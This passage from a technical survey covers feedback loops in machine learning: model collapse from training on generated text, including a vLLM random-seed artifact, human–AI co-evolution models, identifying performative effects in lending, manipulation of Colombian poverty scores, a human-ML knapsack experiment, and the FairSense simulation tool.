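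Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove a similar result for finite samples. Their model estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from a growing pool of real and generated samples, without knowing which are real. Take each round's new real samples as a share of the whole pool. The estimates converge to the true values if and only if the sum of these shares over all rounds is infinite. This condition holds if real samples make up a constant, nonzero share of each new batch.

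The estimate of the mean improves about as fast as it would with real data alone, provided that no more than half of each batch is synthetic. Above that share, improvement slows, becoming arbitrarily slow as the real share approaches zero. The threshold follows from Hardt's exponent, c. Sampling errors shrink like t^(−1/2) and inherited errors like t⁻ᶜ, so inherited errors dominate once c is below 1/2. Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 pictures with various real shares, and the results broadly agreed with the theory.

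Keeping old data also limits the error from finite samples, which the calculation with unlimited data leaves out. If a developer starts with 100 real samples and then adds only synthetic ones, the estimated variance in Turgeman and Tirer's model is on average at least 98% of the true value, however many rounds follow, though it doesn't converge to the true value. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that in linear regression, with probability one, the error grows without limit if the data is replaced each round but not if all of it is kept.

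*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data don't stop collapse, and argues from the geometry of the problem that prevention takes more human data than earlier work implied. Its disagreement with that work may be partly about time. A loop that needs a thousand times as many rounds to halve its error does converge, but a developer who trains ten models won't see it. The results on bell curves also don't show whether a model keeps a particular rare phrase.

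### A collapse that came from the random numbers

In experiments, language models have often degraded much faster than this theory predicts, with the same phrases filling the output within ten generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced such a collapse to the software that picks the words. They had eight small models, of 1 to 4 billion parameters, continue thousands of Wikipedia passages. In each generation they retrained a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of the continuations, with no new human text.

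A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word fragment), and the software that runs it uses random numbers to pick one. With a fixed seed, the software in this case, vLLM, used the same random numbers for every passage in a batch and reused them in the next generation. A token favored by those numbers was therefore picked in many unrelated texts. Training then made that token more probable, and the same random numbers favored it again, so it was picked even more often.

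Liu and Han describe this with a rule for a single token. Let p be its probability and v its random number, where a low v is lucky. The token appears in roughly

exp(−v(1 − p)/p)

of the texts, and training moves p part of the way towards that share. At v = 0.1, a token with p = 5% appears in 15% of texts and heads towards all of them. One that starts below about 2.7% dies out. The loop has two stable equilibria and a boundary between their basins, like the opinion model.

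For one of the models, StableLM-2-1.6B, the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique changed as follows over three generations:

| Random numbers | At the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts and repeated every generation | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Shared, but new every generation | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Different for each text, repeated every generation | 0.999 | 0.998 |
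| Different for each text and every generation | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Seven of the models collapsed with shared, repeated random numbers but kept their variety with independent ones. The collapse also changed the models themselves. When Liu and Han gave the collapsed StableLM model independent random numbers, its dominant phrase still opened 46% of its texts.

Training on generated text can still fail with independent numbers. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, as theory would suggest, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. One of them produced strings of brackets and punctuation that still scored as diverse on the measure of variety. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one published experiment but didn't check how many others it affects, so it may or may not explain earlier reports of fast collapse. They ran most of their own conditions only once.

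### When people change along with the model

All the results on fresh human text assume that people keep writing as they did before. In Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, human ability H, data quality Q and model capability M change together. With the constants renamed, and their rules for synthetic content substituted, the equations are

dH/dt = k₁(1 − u) − k₂uH + r_H

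dQ/dt = k₃H − k₄uM + r_Q

dM/dt = k₅Q − k₆uM + r_M.

The reliance parameter u runs from 0, where people do all their own thinking, to 1, where they leave it to the model. More reliance slows the growth of human ability and adds synthetic content, which harms the data and later the model. The r terms stand for outside support such as education, data curation and better model design.

Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. At low reliance, all three quantities grow. At moderate reliance with enough outside support, they level off in a "fragile equilibrium". At high reliance, human ability and data quality decline while the model settles at a state with little diversity. Their evidence is a small simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate each regime, and they don't claim that the equations describe real people quantitatively.

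They also claim that the good equilibrium loses stability when u passes a critical value, but this doesn't follow from these equations. With u fixed, H doesn't depend on Q or M and returns to its equilibrium at rate k₂u. The Jacobian for Q and M has trace −k₆u and determinant k₄k₅u, so both eigenvalues have negative real parts. Every u above zero therefore gives exactly one equilibrium, which is stable. The table shows where it lies when every k is 1 and there is no outside support.

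| Reliance u | Human ability | Data quality | Model capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Everything gets gradually worse as reliance, u, increases. Wu and colleagues define the critical value as the u at which data quality falls fastest, which in this example is the lowest u tested. To produce a real tipping point, the equations would need an additional mechanism, such as reliance that grows as the model improves.

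The paper predicts that reliance on AI will reduce the variety of words in human writing, but leaves the test to future work. The human evidence it cites is a study of essay writing with an AI assistant (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) and an older study of internet search, from which it claims that such tools reduce mental engagement and memory. Neither effect implies that people's writing becomes more alike. Pedreschi and colleagues report an observation closer to that claim from a music service, where Fleder and colleagues found that users who saw recommendations bought more and became more similar in what they bought. That finding concerns buying, not writing, and Pedreschi and colleagues caution that observational studies of this kind have difficulty establishing causes.

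Measuring a change in human writing is also harder than measuring the variety of published text. Published text may become more uniform because models wrote more of it, even if the writing people do unaided is as varied as ever. Adding fresh human text works as a remedy in that case, but not if people's own writing habits have changed.

A small calculation shows the difference. Let h be the rate at which people use an expression and m the rate at which the model uses it. The model learns from a share c of human text, and people move a fraction α of the way towards the model's usage:

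m(t+1) = ch(t) + (1 − c)m(t)

h(t+1) = (1 − α)h(t) + αm(t).

The two rates converge to

(ch(0) + αm(0))/(c + α).

If people start out using the expression 10% of the time and the model 2%, and c and α are both 0.1, both end at 6%. Human text makes up a tenth of the training data in every round, so the loop meets Hardt's condition, but the expression never returns to its original frequency. Every point where h equals m is an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a line, as in Raab and Liu's model of copying.

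### Which classifier results still apply

The contraction theorem applies most directly to generated text. When the human source is fixed, retraining contracts for any constant c above zero, because human text enters from outside the loop. In the last example, the gap between people and model also contracts, since it is multiplied by 1 − c − α each round. The theorem does not apply to the pair as a whole, because nothing returns their common level to its starting value.

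For recommenders, the theorem applies only if the platform responds smoothly and understates people's leanings (g below 1 in the opinion model). The threshold rule is not smooth, because a tiny change of opinion at 0.5 switches the content from one extreme to the other, and no finite sensitivity can bound that jump. Basins of attraction and invariant sets do not require such a bound, so they still apply.

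Finite samples matter more for text than for the classifiers the theorem covers. A text model can be close to human text on average and still have lost a phrase completely, and without fresh data it may be unable to recover it.

The long-run optimal classifier is the hardest idea to transfer. A lender can judge a classifier by whether borrowers repay, and repayment means the same thing before and after people respond to the classifier. But a platform that measures its success by engagement relies on preferences that its own recommendations have changed. In the example with double-counted engagement, the user who began at 0.3 ends up delighted with content that matched only 30% of the original opinion. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether the earlier or the later preferences count, which can't be determined from the loss function.

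## Measuring how people respond

All the equilibria in the earlier sections depend on an assumed transition map. A lender that wants to predict its own equilibrium has to estimate the map, and it can't do that from records collected under a single classifier, however many borrowers they cover.

### One data set, four futures

Suppose a lender forecasts each borrower's arrears y from their debt x. The forecast is θx, and the lender uses it to set the terms of the loan. On average, arrears follow

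y = ax + ε(θx),

where a is the direct effect of debt and ε is the effect of the forecast. If a high forecast leads to higher interest, ε is positive. If it leads the lender to offer help, ε may be negative.

The lender starts with θ = 0.5 and finds that arrears average 0.6x. It now knows that a + 0.5ε = 0.6, but infinitely many pairs of a and ε satisfy this equation. The table shows what happens for four of these pairs as the lender retrains, each time setting θ to the last observed ratio of arrears to debt.

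| Response to the forecast | a | ε | Arrears/debt, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Against it | 0.90 | −0.6 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| With it, moderately | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| With it, strongly | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.83 | grows without limit |

All four rules fit the first round equally well, and a larger sample would not show which is correct. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a general version of this for forecasts that affect outcomes but not features. If the forecast is a fixed function of the features, two people with the same features always get the same forecast, so the records never show what outcome a different forecast would have led to. A model that ignores the forecast can therefore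 fit the records perfectly.

Such a model fails once the lender changes its classifier. Under squared error, the model's average loss rises by ε² times the mean squared difference between the old and new forecasts. In the third row, changing θ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises this loss by 0.0064 times the average of x².

A lender whose retraining has converged is in the same position, because its classifier no longer changes and each new round only gives the lender an equation it already has.

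### Variation that reveals the response

A second classifier gives a second equation. In the third row, θ rises by 0.1 and the ratio of arrears to debt rises by 0.08, so ε is 0.8. But this estimate holds only if the change in classifier caused the whole rise in the ratio, and a recession could have had the same effect.

A staggered deployment can separate the two. The lender introduces the new classifier in half of its branches and keeps the old one in the rest. If the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.71 with the new classifier and from 0.60 to 0.63 with the old one, the new classifier accounts for 0.08 of the 0.11 rise. This assumes that the two halves would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that borrowers at one branch don't react to the rules at another. The lender also has to give borrowers enough time to respond before comparing the branches. If only a tenth had responded by then,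 the difference would be 0.008 and ε would appear to be 0.08.

The lender could instead randomise within a single round, by adding noise to each forecast or varying the approval threshold, so that borrowers with the same debt are treated differently. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that random forecasts identify how people would respond to any new classifier, provided that it gives each person a forecast within the range they could already have received. Noise that an institution adds to protect privacy would be enough. For a lender, however, randomising forecasts would mean setting interest rates partly by chance, and they note that regulation is currently an obstacle.

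They also describe two cases in which a classifier without any randomness is enough. One uses a mismatch in complexity. If the lender's forecast is 0.5x + 0.1x², average arrears are

y = (a + 0.5ε)x + 0.1εx².

If arrears would rise in a straight line without the forecast, any curve must come from the forecast, and a coefficient of 0.08 on x² means that ε is 0.8. Modern models are often more complex than the relationships they predict, so this method may work in many settings. But the lender can't check the straight-line assumption against the same records, and if arrears curve upwards for some other reason, the estimate of ε is wrong.

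The effect of a decision can also be measured when the decision depends on a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but get different decisions, so a jump in outcomes there measures the decision's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It measures the effect only near the cutoff, unless the effects of features and decisions on the outcome are additive.

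All these methods need a record of each person's forecast as well as their features and outcome. With such records, an institution can use the forecast as another input when predicting the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how Perdomo and colleagues applied this approach to Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout. If warnings lead to effective help, a student with a higher predicted risk should be less likely to drop out than an otherwise similar student with a lower predicted risk.

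A further problem is that when people change their features, the records contain only the altered ones. To measure the change, a researcher needs to know what the features would otherwise have been, either from data collected before people had a reason to alter them or from a source where they never had one. A study of Colombian poverty scores had both kinds of data.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

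From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, and some time after July 1997 it gave municipal officials the formula.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. (The figures here come from the working paper; a journal published the study in 2011.) Without manipulation, about as many people should score just above 47 as just below it. Through 1997, they found no clear drop in the number of people at that point. Their estimate of the drop rose from 0.02 in 1997 to 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001, then levelled off at about 1.55.

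The timing suggests that the release of the formula caused the drop at 47, and Camacho and Conover ruled out several other explanations. They applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score, and found no such drop, so the 1999 recession is an unlikely cause. They also found no sign that municipalities had turned to poorer neighbourhoods in later years.

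Much of the manipulation seems to have come from officials rather than applicants. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that three million people had altered scores, in a country of about 40 million.

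Two details bear on the models in earlier sections. Many models assume that people change their features just enough to pass, but a score of 31 is far below the cutoff, and the suspicious scores were concentrated between 35 and 47. Adaptation also took years. The drop in 1998 was only about half its size in 2001, so a researcher who stopped after one year would have missed much of the response. (The comparison is approximate, because municipalities interviewed different households each year.)

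The strength of the response also varied with local politics. In the six months before mayoral elections, the drop was larger where the previous election had been closer. A one standard deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a drop 0.18 standard deviations larger. This estimate rests on only 132 observations, but the association was absent a year before elections and in the half-year before the campaign. A model with one fixed sensitivity for the whole country would not capture this variation.

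Even before officials had the formula, the number of interviews rose around elections. At the time, many people believed an interview was enough to qualify. The scoring system therefore affected who entered the data before it visibly affected their scores.

Manipulation also undermines the cutoff as a natural experiment. Families just below 47 included some whose scores officials had lowered, so they were no longer comparable with families just above. Camacho and Conover warn that researchers who ignore this can misjudge how the insurance affected people's health.

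The study measures a response to one formula with one main cutoff. The government did not refit the formula to the altered data, so the study can't show where a cycle of retraining and manipulation would have ended. For its second census, which began in 2003, the government used a new formula and kept it secret.

### People who correct a model

In another kind of loop, a model's predictions can change the labels but not the truth they are meant to record. For example, a doctor makes a diagnosis with a model's help, and the hospital trains the next model on that diagnosis. A bad prediction doesn't change the patient's illness, but it can mislead the doctor and so add a wrong diagnosis to the next model's training data.

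*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes the feedback loop between people and models with a curve that gives the quality of people's answers for each level of model quality. If the next model learns those answers perfectly, its quality equals theirs, so the curve also shows how model quality changes from one round to the next. Quality rises where people improve on the model's answers, falls where they make them worse, and stays the same at an equilibrium, where they do neither. A hospital can't tell a good equilibrium from a bad one by checking how well the model agrees with its doctors, because agreement is perfect at both.

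To measure such a curve, the researchers needed a task with a known best answer. They chose the knapsack problem, in which a person picks from 18 items with different weights and values to get the highest total value within a weight limit. They recruited 1,408 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform and analysed the results of 1,289. Each person solved ten problems, with three minutes for each. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the best possible value.

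People who worked alone under the same bonus scheme achieved 90.9%. With the worst model they achieved 89.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, and with the best model 92.6%. A 20-point improvement in the model therefore raised people's results by only about 3 points.

A straight line through the results for the worst and best models has a slope of about 0.16, well within the range for a stable equilibrium. If a company started with the 72% model and each new model matched people's previous answers, quality would rise from 72% to 89.4%, then 92.2%, then 92.6%. Sühr and colleagues place the equilibrium at about 92%, because people's improvement on the best model was too small to distinguish from zero.

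This equilibrium is an inference, because the researchers trained all six models on optimal solutions, not on participants' answers. Retraining on participants' answers would have required several experiments in sequence. A model trained that way would learn people's typical mistakes, which people might find harder to spot. Sühr and colleagues think such models are unlikely to follow exactly the same path. The result also depends on how they measure quality. When they counted only perfect solutions, people still improved on the best model, so there was no equilibrium in the range they tested.

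Bonuses for better solutions had no detectable effect on people working without a model. Participants sometimes submitted their own solution when it was worse than the model's, even though they could see the value of both. A simpler change, automatically keeping the better of the two, would have raised the whole curve and therefore the equilibrium.

### Real records, invented responses

Neither study observed a complete feedback loop, because nobody retrained the Colombian formula or the knapsack models on people's responses. Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete survey recorded only stated intentions.

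Most of the other numbers in this literature come from semi-synthetic simulations, which combine real records with an assumed response. The usual data sets are FICO credit scores, COMPAS court records and Adult, a collection of American census records on income. The assumed response can determine the conclusion, as the two lending simulations with opposite results on demographic parity showed.

These simulations are still useful for testing a method. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took census records on income, chose how people would respond to a forecast, and checked whether their method could recover that response. It did when one of their conditions held. When none did, adding the forecast as an input made predictions worse under a new classifier. Because the response was simulated, the experiment doesn't show how forecasts affect real incomes.

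Deriving people's responses from economic theory doesn't remove the problem. Strategic classification usually assumes that everyone knows the classifier and responds rationally. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that these assumptions produce sharp jumps in behaviour that often don't match observation. The equilibria can also disappear if even a small fraction of people don't behave strategically. Adding noise to the assumed responses makes the conclusions more robust.

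### Working with a bound

An institution may not need the whole transition map. If it has a reliable upper limit on the sensitivity ε, and the population has no memory, it can rule out some classifiers without deploying them. The loss of a new classifier θ′ on the population it would produce then differs from its loss on today's population by at most

Kε‖θ′ − θ‖,

where K is, as before, the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the data.

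Suppose this bound is 0.1 and the current classifier has a loss of 0.15. An alternative with a loss of 0.30 on today's data would have a loss of at least 0.20 after people respond, so the institution can reject it. An alternative with a loss of 0.22 could end up anywhere from 0.12 to 0.32, so the institution would have to deploy it to find out whether it is better. Jagadeesan and colleagues' search method, described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, uses this idea to deploy only classifiers that could still be the best.

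Hardt and colleagues proposed measuring "performative power", the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by choosing from a given set of actions. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. A response measured in a city with one navigation service may therefore change after a second one opens.

When data are scarce, even a wrong model of how people respond can help. Lin and Zrnic divide the excess loss from using such a model into a part due to the model's error, which more data does not reduce, and a part due to limited data, which halves when the sample quadruples. If the first part is small, using a simple model can produce a better classifier than a search that assumes almost nothing but needs far more data.

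### Finding out which assumptions matter

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for developers who can't determine before deployment how people will respond. The developer lists design choices, such as model type, and uncertain features of the environment, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. The tool simulates the feedback loop under many combinations of these settings, repeating each simulation until the margin of error is below 5% of the average result.

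The tool scores each run by how much unfairness increases from its starting level, using either the average or the largest increase. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in this score comes from each parameter and from each pair of parameters together. A parameter counts as important if it explains at least 1% of the variation.

| Case | Combinations | Measure of unfairness | Change over the simulation | Most important parameter | Variation explained |
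|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants | up 3.2 points on average | lender's decision rule | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | gap in average risk score between men and women | from 0.25% to 2.86% | type of model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | uneven police allocation across districts | from 0.7% to 21.5% | share of crimes discovered outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

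In the first two cases a design choice mattered most, so developers could improve the outcome without knowing the environment exactly. In the policing case the most important parameter was a feature of the environment. Unfairness grew less when police discovered more of the crime outside the hotspots.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters, so the tool can also run a sample in which every pair of parameter values appears together at least once. For ten yes-or-no choices, this takes 12 combinations instead of 1,024. In the lending case, running 33 combinations gave a ranking similar to that from all 768 and took 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

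In the lending test, a lender that maximised profit scored better than one that followed equal opportunity, but the score measures only the largest increase in the approval gap. A lender that starts with a large gap and keeps it would get a perfect score.

The rankings also depend on the ranges the developer enters. In the lending case, a default lowered the borrower's score by between 16 and 40 points, and the exact number explained only 1.4% of the variation. A wider range might have increased that share. If the developer leaves out a response, such as rejected applicants giving up on applying, it can't appear in the ranking.

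She and her colleagues did not compare their simulations with real outcomes, and they know of no data that would allow it. Trying every combination on real people would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they compared two of the cases with earlier theory and found similar conclusions. This is limited support, because the simulations' rules of response come from the same line of work.

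A ranking can still guide measurement. In the policing case, the parameter to measure first is the share of crimes that police discover outside the predicted hotspots. A department that patrols only predicted hotspots learns little about this share, but could begin to estimate it by also patrolling a random sample of other places.
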